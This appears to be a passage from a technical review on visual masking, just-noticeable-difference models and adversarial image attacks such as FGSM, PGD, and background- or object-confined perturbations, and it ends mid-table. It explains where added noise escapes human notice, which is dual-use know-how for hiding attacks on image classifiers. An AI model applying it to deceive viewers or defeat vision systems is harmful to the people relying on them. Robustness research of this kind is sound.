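Thresholds rose more steeply with contrast in Sebastian and colleagues' experiment than in the others. As contrast increases from 6 to 29 per cent, the threshold rises by a factor of 6.2 under their formula, 4.8 under a strictly proportional rule, 3.2 under Winkler and Süsstrunk's slope for white noise, and 2.7 under Legge and Foley's exponent for gratings.

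One likely reason is that observers in the other two experiments could compare the same background with and without the signal, while Sebastian and colleagues' observers saw one image and had to allow for whatever the background might contain. If so, the sensitivity weight is more accurate for viewers who don't have the original image than for those who do.

A viewer without the original also doesn't know in advance how busy the background will be. To test whether this matters, Sebastian and colleagues picked a bin at random on each trial and varied the target's strength with it. Accuracy hardly changed. The simple detector would have done worse, because a single cut-off can't suit both quiet and busy patches. They proposed that people in effect divide the template's response by the luminance, contrast and similarity of the surroundings, a form of gain control that lets a fixed cut-off work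 for all backgrounds.

### Why contrast alone predicts poorly

Alam, Vilankar and colleagues (2014), in *Local masking in natural images*, obtained results that look much less orderly. They measured a threshold at each location in 30 photographs, using patches 85 pixels (1.9 degrees) wide. The target was vertically oriented noise centred on 3.7 cycles per degree, and the observer had to pick it out from three alternatives. The resulting map of each photograph shows how much noise was needed at each point before people detected a change.

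Of the simple features of a patch, sharpness correlated best with the threshold, at 0.7. No other simple feature exceeded 0.52, so each of the others accounts for at most about 27% of the variation in thresholds. A gain-control model did better than sharpness, with an average correlation of 0.79.

The three experiments differ in ways that affect how well contrast could do:

| | Winkler and Süsstrunk | Sebastian and colleagues | Alam and colleagues |
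|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added | White or band-limited noise | Grating or plaid, 4 cycles per degree | Vertical noise, 3.7 cycles per degree |
| Same background with and without the pattern? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other properties held constant | None | Two of luminance, contrast and similarity | None |
| Each threshold describes | One image | A bin of many similar patches | One patch |

Sebastian and colleagues found an orderly effect of contrast because they held luminance and similarity constant, whereas Alam and colleagues let everything vary as it does in photographs. The formula for σ shows how that variation can affect a correlation. The next table gives the formula's thresholds for the grating at the median luminance, scaled up to human performance and expressed as percentages of the maximum luminance.

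| Contrast | Similarity 0.16 | Similarity 0.25 | Similarity 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 29% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

The threshold increases with contrast in every column. Yet a patch with a contrast of 12 per cent and high similarity has a threshold of 2.9, while a patch with a contrast of 29 per cent and low similarity has a threshold of only 2.2. Anyone who judged the two by contrast alone would put the noise in the wrong patch. (The corners of the table are predictions, since Sebastian and colleagues varied one property at a time. Their pilot data suggested that the effects multiply in roughly this way.)

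Averaging is another part of the explanation. A bin's threshold describes hundreds of patches together, so the peculiarities of individual patches cancel out, but they remain in Alam and colleagues' maps.

Contrast can also be unevenly distributed inside a patch. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, describe earlier work from Geisler's laboratory showing that, among backgrounds with equal luminance, contrast and similarity, people detect a target more easily if the background varies more from place to place within the target's area. A patch that is half wall and half foliage could have the same overall contrast as one filled with faint gravel, but the noise over the wall would be easier to see. This agrees with what Winkler and Süsstrunk's observers said about finding the easiest spot. Alam and colleagues' patches were more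 than twice as wide as Sebastian and colleagues', so they had more room for such mixtures.

Sharpness may predict thresholds better than the other simple features because it is always low in a blurred patch, whereas variance can be high there. A blurred patch may contain little at the frequency of the noise, so sharpness may be a rough measure of how similar the patch is to the noise. Alam and colleagues' correlations can't confirm this.

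Chandler, Gaubatz and Hemami (2009), in *A patch-based structural masking model with an application to compression*, found that the standard masking model did not work well across textures, structures and edges with a single set of constants. They recommended classifying each patch first and choosing the model's parameters to match. A later dissertation, *Modeling of human perception for near-threshold local distortion in natural images*, predicted Alam and colleagues' thresholds by adding a measure of how familiar the structure in a patch is. If people notice flaws more easily in structures they recognise, a measure of variation in pixel values alone will not capture that effect.

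### Noise that strengthens or weakens an edge

The similarity measure ignores whether the light parts of the noise fall on light or dark parts of the image. *Spatial structure, phase, and the contrast of natural images* (Rideaux, West and colleagues, 2022) showed that this alignment can determine whether people see the noise.

Rideaux and colleagues used targets that looked like tiny blurred edges, light on one side and dark on the other. A program placed the targets on the strongest edges in a photograph of an object, at the same orientation, or placed them according to the edges of a different photograph. Observers saw two different photographs side by side, with the same overall contrast, and chose the one containing targets. They did better when the targets lined up with the photograph's own edges. The researchers had expected the opposite, because aligned targets are more similar to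 their background and Sebastian and colleagues had found that similarity makes detection harder.

In a second experiment, the researchers reversed light and dark in the aligned targets. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The reversed targets reduce the contrast of the edges beneath them, whereas the original targets increase it. Without the original photograph for comparison, a slightly weaker edge doesn't look as if anything has been added to it.

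All three observers were co-authors, although two of them did not know the specific manipulations during the first experiment. In the second experiment, they completed 800 trials each and scored 45, 50 and 51 per cent on the reversed targets, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. It may not hold for every image, since Rideaux and colleagues' own illustration includes a simple edge on which the reversed target is easy to see.

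Ignoring whether a change strengthens or softens an edge is a more serious problem for adversarial noise than a poorly chosen window. Reversing the sign of every change in a perturbation doesn't alter its L0, L2 and L∞ norms, or the sensitivity weight, which depends only on the original image. Yet one version may visibly strengthen an edge while the other softens it without anyone noticing. Random noise does some of each, but an attack computes its noise from the image and the model, so strengthening and softening need not balance.

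Zhang and colleagues then tested both kinds of similarity in the task that Sebastian and colleagues had used. Their three observers had higher thresholds when the background shared the target's frequencies and orientations. Within each level of that similarity, thresholds fell as the light and dark parts of the target and background lined up more closely, so a target that reinforced the background pattern was easier to see than one that cancelled it. The two earlier findings are therefore compatible.

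The simple template detector does not predict this pattern, because its thresholds are lowest when background and target are unrelated, and rise equally whether the background reinforces the target or opposes it. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the human pattern by adding slight uncertainty about the target's position to the detector. They measured this uncertainty separately in two observers by asking them whether a clearly visible target lay left or right of centre. Its standard deviation was about 3.4 minutes of arc, nearly a quarter of one cycle of the target.

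An observer who is unsure of the target's position also has to check for matches nearby. A background with reversed stripes already contains a good match half a cycle away, and adding the target weakens that match. The best match the observer finds can then be weaker when the target is present than when it is absent. This would fit another observation by Zhang and colleagues, that accuracy for faint targets was systematically below 50 per cent.

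### Distortions in scenes and textures

Other experiments alter the content of a photograph instead of adding a pattern to it. In *Image content is more important than Bouma’s Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) replaced a circular area with artificial texture and asked four observers which of two images had been changed. The area was centred 6 degrees from the point of gaze, in either a texture-like region, such as grass, gravel or fur, or a scene-like region, with long edges and borders between objects.

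In texture-like regions, observers performed close to chance even when the altered area had a radius of nearly 5 degrees and almost reached the point of gaze. In scene-like regions, they readily detected alterations of the three largest of the four sizes. One author sorted the regions by eye, but five other people agreed with 89 per cent of her classifications on average. All the photographs had the same overall contrast, though the contrast of individual regions could differ.

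In one of their illustrations, they altered the lettering on a street sign and some brickwork in the same photograph. The change to the sign is visible in peripheral vision because it breaks the high-contrast outlines of the letters, while the change to the brickwork is hard to notice even when viewers look straight at it. Lettering has a very high local standard deviation, so by the sensitivity weight, the sign would be an excellent place to hide noise, even though the change is easier to see there.

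In *The visibility of Eidolon distortions in things and stuff*, Mahncke, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues (2025) found the same difference with a larger group and a more objective way of choosing images. An Eidolon distortion shifts the pixels of an image in random directions that vary smoothly from place to place. Its reach setting controls how far the pixels move, and its grain setting controls how coarse the pattern of movement is. Participants looked at a fixed point while three images appeared in turn to the right of it, and they picked the odd one out. In data from 26 people, the threshold for reach was higher for textures than for scenes at all five grain settings.

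The images that Mahncke and colleagues classed as textures had low contrast energy, a statistic that is higher when an image contains edges of many different strengths. The distortion was therefore harder to see in images with less contrast energy, the reverse of what a simple contrast rule would predict. However, the perturbation budgets were not equal. Moving a pixel a given distance changes its value more near a strong edge, and the mean squared change in pixel values was larger in scenes. Some of the advantage of textures must therefore come from their pixel values changing less at the same reach.

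Mahncke and colleagues also tested how well twelve measures of image difference predicted people's answers. The best predictor was the change in texture statistics that Portilla and Simoncelli had developed for synthesising textures. The mean squared change in pixel values did about as well as most of the measures that take spatial frequency into account. Even the texture statistics predicted answers much less well than a reference model that used the distortion's settings and allowed for differences between individual images and participants.

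Both experiments tested peripheral vision with distortions that preserve much of the local texture. Gravel in a photograph still looks like gravel after its stones are moved, but pixel noise could add a new grain to it. The results are strong evidence that structure matters, but they don't measure how much adversarial noise a texture will hide from someone looking straight at it.

### Masking of colour changes

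Winkler and Süsstrunk tested only changes in luminance, but most attacks on colour photographs also change colour. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* reports thresholds for distortions in the Cb and Cr channels, which represent the blue and red content of an image separately from its brightness. Variance, entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the pixel values are) and edge density all correlated relatively strongly with the thresholds. Neural networks and support vector machines, another machine-learning method, predicted the thresholds best by combining several features, and a modified version of Watson and Solomon's model did reasonably well. Local variance may therefore be a better guide for noise in colour than Alam and colleagues' results suggest it is for noise in brightness.

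## Models that estimate the largest invisible change at each pixel

Measuring a single threshold takes many trials, so nobody can measure one for every pixel of every photograph. Engineers who compress or watermark images instead use models that estimate the threshold at each pixel from the image alone, producing a just-noticeable-difference (JND) map. Designers of these models have gradually moved away from using simple variation in pixel values to judge how well a region hides changes.

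### Luminance, contrast and a rule for combining them

Chou and Li published the first model that worked directly on pixel values in 1995, with one term for brightness and one for contrast. Versions of it are still in use, for example in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which uses one to adjust the strength of the changes it makes to an image. The formulas here come from Wu, Li and colleagues, who kept both terms and added a third in *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity* (2017).

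The luminance term depends on B, the mean grey level around the pixel:

LA = 17 × (1 − √(B/127)) if B is below 127,

LA = 3 + 3 × (B − 127)/128 otherwise.

By this formula, a uniform area at level 200 can hide a change of 4.7 levels, and one at level 20 can hide 10.3. (The formula for dark areas falls to 0 at 127, where the other starts at 3, so the printed version has probably lost a "+ 3".)

The contrast term depends on the gradient G, which measures how steeply the levels change around the pixel. To calculate it, add up the three values in the column to the right of the pixel, subtract the three in the column to the left, and divide by 3. Do the same with the rows below and above. G is the square root of the sum of the two squared results. The masking is then

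MC = 0.115 × 16 × G^2.4 / (G² + 26²).

This masking curve has the same form and exponents as the response curve that Legge and Foley fitted to their grating data. But in Legge and Foley's model, the threshold depends on the slope of the curve and, when the mask is strong, rises with roughly the 0.6 power of the mask's contrast. In the models here, the amount of masking is the value of the curve, which rises with the 0.4 power of the gradient where the gradient is steep.

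The last step combines the terms. Because their effects overlap, the model adds them and subtracts 30 per cent of the smaller one:

threshold = LA + MC − 0.3 × min(LA, MC).

Yang and colleagues introduced this rule in 2005, and *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) uses it with the same constant in an adversarial attack.

The next table gives these two terms for the centre pixel of the near-flat, edge and shuffled patches, using each patch's mean as B. It also includes a fourth patch, made by swapping the first two values in the shuffled patch's top row. The fourth patch's rows are 100 150 150, 150 150 100 and 100 150 150.

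| Patch | Local standard deviation | Gradient | LA | MC | Threshold (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-flat | 0.31 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Edge | 23.6 | 50 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| Shuffled | 23.6 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Shuffled, one swap | 23.6 | 16.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

The model also predicts that smooth areas hide less noise, but the differences are much smaller than the sensitivity weight implies. In the model, the edge patch can hide about three times as much noise as the near-flat patch, while the weight implies 75 times as much. Most of this gap comes from the model's luminance term, which allows a change of about three levels even on a perfectly uniform background.

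The results for the disordered patches are less believable. In the shuffled patch, every row and column contains exactly one 100, so all the differences cancel and the model's contrast value at the centre is zero. This is an accident of the arrangement, and swapping two values removes it. Even after the swap, the model's estimate of the largest invisible change is twice as high for the edge as for the disordered patch. It should be lower for the edge if people notice changes on edges more easily than in texture.

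### Why edges hide less than texture

The contrast term has this bias because of how researchers developed it. Wu, Shi and colleagues report in *Just Noticeable Difference Estimation For Images with Free-Energy Principle* (2013) that it came from experiments on a regular luminance edge, and that the luminance term came from experiments on uniform backgrounds. Neither set of experiments included textures such as gravel or grass. Yang and colleagues added an edge detector to make their model put less noise on edges, but the detector did not measure how much noise a texture could hide.

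Luo and colleagues cite a 2010 model by Liu and colleagues for the claim about variance. Liu and colleagues designed it to solve both problems by splitting the image in two. The structural image contains smooth areas with sharp boundaries, like a cartoon, and the textural image contains the rest. They estimated edge masking from the structural image and texture masking from the textural one. In a companion paper, they said that this avoids setting the threshold too low in textured areas.

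The split relies on total variation, which in its simplest form is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. In the edge patch, each row has one step of 50 levels and the columns have none, so the total is 150. In the shuffled patch, the steps add up to 200 along the rows and 200 down the columns, so the total is 400. This kind of decomposition computes a structural image that stays close to the original but has low total variation. A clean boundary adds little to the total, so it stays in the structural image, while small fluctuations add a lot and end up in the textural image.

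Total variation therefore distinguishes between two patches that have similar sensitivity weights. An attack that follows Liu and colleagues' reasoning would put less noise along the edge than in the disordered patch.

Their method still has trouble with regular patterns. Wu, Li and colleagues found that it protected most of the outlines in a photograph of buildings but put so much noise on a fence that the damage was obvious. The method treats a fence as texture because it has many steps between light and dark, but viewers know what a row of identical bars should look like.

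### Disorder that viewers cannot predict

The free-energy model of 2013 estimates the largest invisible change at each pixel by measuring how predictable the pixel is. It is based on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it sees and ignores details it can't predict. On this theory, a change to a straight line on a plain background is easier to spot than a change to one blade of grass in a lawn, because the brain can't predict individual blades.

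The model predicts each pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, which in the paper's example are the other 120 pixels in an 11 by 11 window. Neighbours get more weight if their values reveal more about the pixel's value, as measured by mutual information. The difference between the real and predicted values is the disorder. Wu and colleagues multiply it by 1.125 to get the disorder threshold, so disorder alone can hide a change of about 22 levels in a pixel that differs from its prediction by 20. They calculate luminance and contrast thresholds for the predicted image and combine them with the disorder threshold, again subtracting 30 per cent of the smaller.

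Like the sensitivity weight, this rule assumes that a region can hide noise in proportion to its variation, but it counts only the variation that can't be predicted from the surroundings. The constant of 1.125 came from viewing tests on four images, and it proved too high for faces. Viewers are very sensitive to changes in faces, and slight noise in the original photographs made the model treat faces as disordered.

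### Counting orientations

Wu, Li and colleagues replaced the prediction step in 2017 with a simpler measure, pattern complexity. They calculate the direction of the gradient at each pixel in a 3 by 3 window, sort the directions into bins 12 degrees wide, and count how many different bins occur. A straight edge has one direction and disordered texture has several. If N is the count, the pattern masking is

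MP = log₂(1 + G) × 0.8 × N^2.7 / (N² + 0.1²).

The model uses MP or MC, whichever is larger, as the masking term in the combining rule.

Counting directions requires a ring of extra pixels around each patch. For the patch with one swap, suppose that the surrounding area looks like this:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | **100** | **150** | **150** | 150 |
| 150 | **150** | **150** | **100** | 150 |
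| 150 | **100** | **150** | **150** | 100 |
| 100 | 150 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

The gradients at the nine bold pixels point in four directions: 0, 45, 90 and −45 degrees (flat spots count as 0). With G = 16.7 and N = 4, MP is 8.7, far above the 1.7 from contrast alone, and the threshold rises from 4.3 to 10.9. If the edge continues straight above and below its patch, N is 1 and MP is 4.5, which is smaller than the contrast term, so the edge's threshold stays at 9.1. The disordered patch can now hide slightly more than the edge, although its gradient is only a third as steep.

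In a photograph of a horse, the contrast term alone put most of the noise along the horse's outline and little in the grass. Adding pattern complexity moved noise from the outline to the grass, and Wu, Li and colleagues judged the result clearly better.

These models treat masking by regular patterns as weak, but Legge and Foley found that regular gratings strongly masked gratings similar to them. A just-noticeable-difference (JND) map contains no information about the noise that will be added, so it can't account for similarity between the noise and the image pattern. At best, its thresholds are reasonable averages for random noise.

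### Starting from what viewers miss

Jiang and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every masking effect or describe how they interact. Their 2021 model instead starts with a degraded image that people can't distinguish from the original. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and converts them into 64 components, ordered by how much of the image's energy they carry. The first few components hold the main shapes, and the later ones hold fine detail.

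The researchers showed 60 participants 500 photographs. For each photograph, participants compared the original with a version rebuilt from one component, then from two, and so on until they saw no difference. The answers for one image averaged 22 components, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so people's sensitivity varied considerably. The components kept at the average cut-off nearly always held more than 99 per cent of the energy, and the model uses this pattern to choose a cut-off for new images. The JND map is the absolute difference between the original and the rebuilt image.

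The map is brightest in textures such as walls and leaves, where the reconstruction loses the most detail. This supports the general claim that changes are harder to see in textured areas, without assuming any masking formula. However, participants judged whether detail was missing, which is a different task from noticing added noise.

Other recent models learn thresholds from data. *HVS-Inspired Signal Degradation Network for Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2022) divides them into two groups. Supervised models train on images for which people have marked the point where distortion becomes visible, but the available datasets covered only compression, out of at least 42 known types of distortion. The other models generate noise and use an image quality formula to check that the image still looks good. This avoids the cost of viewing tests, but the formula's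 errors in predicting what people see carry over to the model.

The data have since improved. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) built a dataset of 106 images and 1,642 JND maps covering 25 types of distortion. *Rethinking and Conceptualizing Just Noticeable Difference* trains a network on pairs of original and visually lossless images that people selected. Wang, Li and Xie's *DDJND* (2025) combines features from pixels and spatial frequencies. *MetaJND* (2024) still reports that such models commonly generalise poorly, because they need large training sets and often suit only certain types of image.

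### Comparing models with shaped noise

Researchers usually test a JND model by using its map to distribute random noise. At each pixel they add or subtract, at random, the map's threshold multiplied by a constant E. They choose E for each model so that every version of the image contains the same total noise energy. If one model's version looks better than the others, its map has placed the noise where people notice it less.

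Wu, Li and colleagues showed 49 people pairs of noisy images based on 12 photographs. One image in each pair was made with their 2017 model and the other with an older model. Viewers scored the difference from 0 for equal quality to 3 for "much better", with negative scores when they preferred the older model. The 2017 model's average score was 0.75 against Liu and colleagues' model, and 1.33 and 1.17 against two models that work on spatial frequencies. Its lead over Liu and colleagues' model was largest on three photographs with large irregular regions, where it scored from 1.54 to 1.85, but viewers slightly preferred the older model on two others.

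The average was only 0.37 against an earlier model by some of the same researchers, which already measured disorder. Most of that came from two photographs of faces, and without them the average would be below 0.2. Measuring disorder clearly helps, but the method seems to matter much less.

These results are good evidence that a fixed amount of noise is better placed in irregular texture than on edges or regular patterns, and that a measure that doesn't distinguish between them loses part of the benefit. But they are poor evidence about how much noise people will fail to see. E rescales every map, so a model whose thresholds were all ten times too high would produce exactly the same images and scores.

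The noise in these tests is also strong. In the examples that Wu, Li and colleagues published, the root-mean-square change is about 12 grey levels, while an attack with a budget of 8/255 can't exceed 8. If half of an image looks like the near-flat patch and half like the textured one, with thresholds of 3.0 and 10.9, a root-mean-square change of 12 levels requires an E of about 1.5. That puts roughly 4.5 levels in the smooth half and 16 in the textured half. Both are above the model's thresholds, so viewers are choosing the less objectionable of two visibly noisy images.

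Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that noise tests don't directly measure how well a model predicts thresholds, and they ran two other comparisons. The table shows four of the eight models they compared. For the viewers' score, 30 people compared noisy versions of 20 photographs with the originals. A score of 0 means equal quality, and −1 means the noisy version was dramatically worse. The map error measures how much each map differs from one derived from measured limits for visually lossless compression, so lower is better. The last column gives the largest amount of noise each model could hide, averaged over the photographs and then converted to grey levels.

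| Model | Viewers' score | Map error | Hidden noise (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2005 | −0.53 | 0.38 | 5.2 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2013 (free energy) | −0.49 | 0.13 | 5.7 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2017 (pattern complexity) | −0.36 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2021 | −0.25 | 0.09 | 5.8 |

The 2017 model does better than the free-energy model in tests with viewers but has the larger map error, so a model that does well in one test may not do well in another. The compression test may also favour Jiang and colleagues' model, since both the test and the model derive a map by discarding detail. Differences between the models are large when the noise is obvious but smaller when it is barely hidden. The newest of the four models hides only about 13 per cent more noise than the one from 2005.

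### Viewing distance and display

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) specify in *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* that a JND applies "under a given viewing condition". The formulas above have no term for that condition, so they allow the same three-level change in the near-flat patch on a phone at arm's length and on a large monitor close to the viewer's face.

The viewing tests don't fill this gap, because each used a narrow range of conditions. In the free-energy study, 16 viewers sat four image heights away from a 512-pixel image, which gives about 36 pixels per degree. Jiang and colleagues' participants sat in a dark room, 45 centimetres from a monitor with a peak luminance of 220 candelas per square metre, at about 30 pixels per degree. A map fitted at that density would allow too little noise on a screen with 60 pixels per degree, where pixel noise is harder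 to see, and too much for someone who enlarges the image.

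## Attacks with one limit for the whole image, and attacks that choose object or background

The most common attacks do not model how visible the noise will be. They set the same noise limit across the whole image and use most of it everywhere, so a clear sky gets about as much noise as the object below it. Other attacks choose a region by what it shows, with some placing the noise on the object and others in the background.

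### Why the sky gets as much noise as the object

Goodfellow and colleagues called their attack the fast gradient sign method. It starts from the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss holds one number for each pixel value, which tells the attacker how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The attack keeps only the sign of each number:

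change = ε × sign(gradient).

Suppose the budget is 8 grey levels. Raising one object pixel by one level adds 0.5 to the loss, and raising one sky pixel by one level adds 0.001. The attack moves both pixels by 8 levels, so to a first approximation the object pixel adds 4 to the loss and the sky pixel adds 0.008. If the photograph has two such sky pixels for every object pixel, the sky holds two-thirds of the noise but provides only about 0.4 per cent of the increase in loss.

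Under an L∞ limit this is still the best choice. The norm is the largest change to any pixel, so once one pixel has moved by 8 levels, moving all the others as far doesn't increase it, and each adds a little to the loss. Under an L2 limit, every pixel's change counts. The best small step would then be proportional to the gradient, and the sky pixel would move 1/500 as far as the object pixel. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a variant that uses the raw gradient in this way, the fast gradient value method. It puts no limit on any single pixel, so it can produce larger local changes.

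Gradients in a real sky may not be as small as in my example. *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) plotted the gradients of several classifiers for the same images. An ordinary classifier's gradient looked noisy, while classifiers trained to resist attacks had gradients that followed the object more closely. Noise in the sky is therefore probably more useful against an ordinary classifier than my numbers imply.

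Projected gradient descent, in the form given in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), starts at a random point within the budget and repeatedly takes a small step along the sign of the gradient. It computes a new gradient before each step, and after each step it moves any value that has gone too far back to the limit. With steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit in four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, however small the gradient is. If the sign keeps flipping, the pixel stays near its starting point. The sky is still noisy in that case, because a random start between −8 and +8 puts each pixel 4 levels from its original value on average.

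Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images from MNIST and CIFAR10. The final losses were very similar, but the perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the limit. Many different perturbations therefore work about equally well on the same image, which suggests that an attacker could choose one that is harder to see. Mądry and colleagues wanted their limit to capture how similar two images look, and left fuller measures of similarity to future research.

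Attacks still use the uniform limit. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls projected gradient descent the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, reports that attacks on pixel values still often use Lp norms. Its opening illustration shows a fast gradient sign attack on a photograph of a robin, with a budget of 4/255, and the survey calls the change imperceptible to humans.

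### The contrast of a few grey levels

To compare a budget with laboratory thresholds, convert grey levels to luminance. On a typical screen, luminance is roughly proportional to the grey level raised to the power 2.2, an exponent known as the display gamma. Take a uniform area at level 128 and let an attack move alternate pixels up and down by 8 levels. The pixels at 136 have 25.1 per cent of the screen's maximum luminance and those at 120 have 19.0 per cent. The contrast is the difference divided by the sum:

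(25.1 − 19.0) / (25.1 + 19.0) ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent.

For small changes, the contrast is approximately 2.2 times the change in grey level divided by the original grey level. The next table compares several budgets with a contrast of 0.3 per cent, which is about what Legge and Foley's observers needed to detect a wide grating of 2 cycles per degree on a plain screen.

| Alternating grey levels | Budget | Contrast | Multiple of the 0.3% threshold |
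|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 129 | a single one-level step | 0.9% | 3 |
| 127 and 129 | 1/255 | 1.7% | 6 |
| 124 and 132 | 4/255 | 6.9% | 23 |
| 120 and 136 | 8/255 | 14% | 46 |
| 108 and 148 | 20/255 | 33% | 111 |

If the noise were as coarse as the grating, people could see even the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Texture would not fully hide noise with a budget of 8/255, because the strongest mask in that experiment raised the threshold to only about 4.5 per cent.

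However, the multiples in the table don't apply to pixel noise at its normal size, because contrast sensitivity is far lower for such fine patterns. On a screen with 60 pixels per degree, a viewer would have to enlarge the image 15 times to bring alternating pixels down to 2 cycles per degree.

Small images need less enlargement, and one dataset that Tong and colleagues used has images 32 pixels wide. If such an image is shown 5 degrees wide (about 4.4 centimetres at a distance of half a metre), a pattern of alternating pixels has a frequency of 3.2 cycles per degree. The grating thresholds are then a much better guide, provided the display doesn't blur the pixels together.

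Adversarial noise also rarely alternates in a regular pattern. If each pixel's sign were random, the noise would contain coarse blotches as well as fine grain. Averaging random changes of 8 levels over squares of 15 by 15 pixels still leaves a typical difference of 8/15, or about half a level. That is a contrast of 0.9 per cent in squares as wide as one stripe of the grating. Because the noise forms blotches rather than stripes, this only roughly suggests that some of it might be visible at a normal distance.

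Colour has the opposite effect. An attack chooses a sign separately for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and when the signs differ, part of the change affects colour instead of luminance. If the three signs were independent, the typical change in luminance would be about a quarter smaller than in the table.

The contrast also depends on the background's grey level. The same change of 8 levels gives a contrast of about 9 per cent in a bright sky at level 200 and about 42 per cent in a shadow at level 40, although room light reflected from the screen lowers the second figure.

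### More noise in the background

Tong and colleagues replaced the single limit with two in their dual-perturbation attack, which allows changes of up to 4/255 on the object and 20/255 in the background. They argued that noise can be visible as long as it doesn't look suspicious, and that viewers will find visible noise more suspicious on the object because they pay more attention there.

The attack uses DeepGaze II, a model that predicts where people will look in an image. In one version, a pixel belongs to the foreground if its predicted share of gaze is above the midpoint of the lowest and highest values in the image. In the other, a segmentation program outlines the object.

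1. It starts with random noise, within the smaller limit in the foreground and the larger one in the background.
2. It computes the gradient of a combined score. This is the classifier's loss plus λ times the share of gaze that DeepGaze II assigns to the foreground.
3. It takes a step in each region separately and brings each region's noise back within its own limit.
4. It joins the two parts and repeats from the second step.

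A larger λ makes the attack try harder to keep predicted gaze on the object.

In one experiment, Tong and colleagues used the attack on a classifier trained to resist projected gradient descent. They set L2 limits of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. The classifier had been trained with a limit of 2 for the whole image, so the extra background noise probably caused most of the drop.

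The evidence that people won't notice the noise is weaker. The foreground usually covers 50 to 60 per cent of an image, and in most cases DeepGaze II assigned it more than 90 per cent of the gaze, even after the attack. But DeepGaze II had also defined the foreground on two of the three datasets. It is a neural network, and whenever λ is above zero, the attack alters pixels to raise its output. A high score might therefore mean that the attack has fooled DeepGaze II, while people look at the noise.

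Tong and colleagues based their design on a psychological theory, feature integration theory, which they summarised as the idea that regions with features unlike their surroundings attract the eye. This creates another difficulty, because strong grain in part of an otherwise clear sky would attract the eye. They recognised the problem and added the gaze term to address it, but neither limit depends on whether the background is smooth.

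### Noise by texture in photographs of places

Le, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples for Location Privacy Protection*, wanted to use adversarial noise to stop landmark-recognition software from working out where people's shared photographs were taken. They ran projected gradient descent against three classifiers at once, with a budget of just under 8 grey levels, and compared several regions in 5,000 photographs.

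Two of the regions came from class activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that lead a classifier to its answer. These parts are sometimes called the classifier's attention, but they needn't match where people look. Le and colleagues found textured regions with an edge detector and further image processing, and treated the rest of the photograph as non-textured. They counted a photograph as protected if the classifier's top five labels didn't include the correct one.

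| Region given noise | Share of the image | Photographs protected |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that all three classifiers relied on | about 25% | about 60% |
| Parts that any of the three relied on | about 50% | over 80% |
| Textured regions | small | under 60% |
| Non-textured regions | the rest | about 80% |
| Whole image | 100% | about 4 points above the second row |

Protection was higher where the noise covered more of the image, so comparing textured with non-textured regions also means comparing small areas with large ones. Area also affects the quality scores. Images with noise only in textured regions scored 99 per cent on the structural similarity index (SSIM), a formula that compares the luminance, contrast and structure of two images. Le and colleagues attribute this score to the small area covered. A fairer test would add noise to the same number of pixels in each kind of region.

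They still preferred non-textured regions to textured ones for the sake of naturalness. They argued that these regions are usually sky, sea or ground, which viewers tend to ignore, so an attacker could even strengthen the noise there. Masking implies the opposite, and the image scores don't support their preference. On a fourth classifier that the attack had not used, noise in non-textured regions protected 18.1 per cent of photographs with an SSIM of 94.9 per cent. Noise in the class-activation regions protected 20.1 per cent with an SSIM of 96.9 per cent. The case for smooth regions therefore depends on the assumption that viewers tend to ignore them, which Le and colleagues did not test.

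The assumption that smooth regions are background is reasonable for many pictures of landmarks, where a detailed building stands against the sky, but it would fail for a picture of a plain white van in front of a hedge.

### A visible patch away from the object

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, did not try to hide their noise, but they did not want it to confuse people about what the picture shows. They replaced a 42-by-42-pixel square, about 2 per cent of the image, with noise, usually near a corner, where it was least likely to cover the main object.

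Researchers trained patches for 14 target labels and placed each one in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With patches limited to valid pixel values, the classifier ranked the attacker's chosen label first in 74.1 per cent of cases. An attacker can therefore often succeed without altering the object. This success rate doesn't measure whether viewers overlook the patch, and a bright square on a plain background would be easy to notice.

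### Noise confined to the object

In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach to Tong and colleagues by allowing noise only on the most prominent object. They could see the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. A separate program finds the object, and the attack divides it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. It raises and lowers each block by about 13 grey levels, picks the block that affects the classifier most, and splits it into smaller blocks to find which parts matter. It repeats this until the classifier makes a mistake or the attack runs out of attempts.

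To compare regions, Dai and colleagues ran the same search on the object, the background, and the whole image. They scored visibility with most apparent distortion (MAD), a formula that estimates how distorted an image looks compared with the original.

| Region searched | Successful attacks | Pixels changed | MAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
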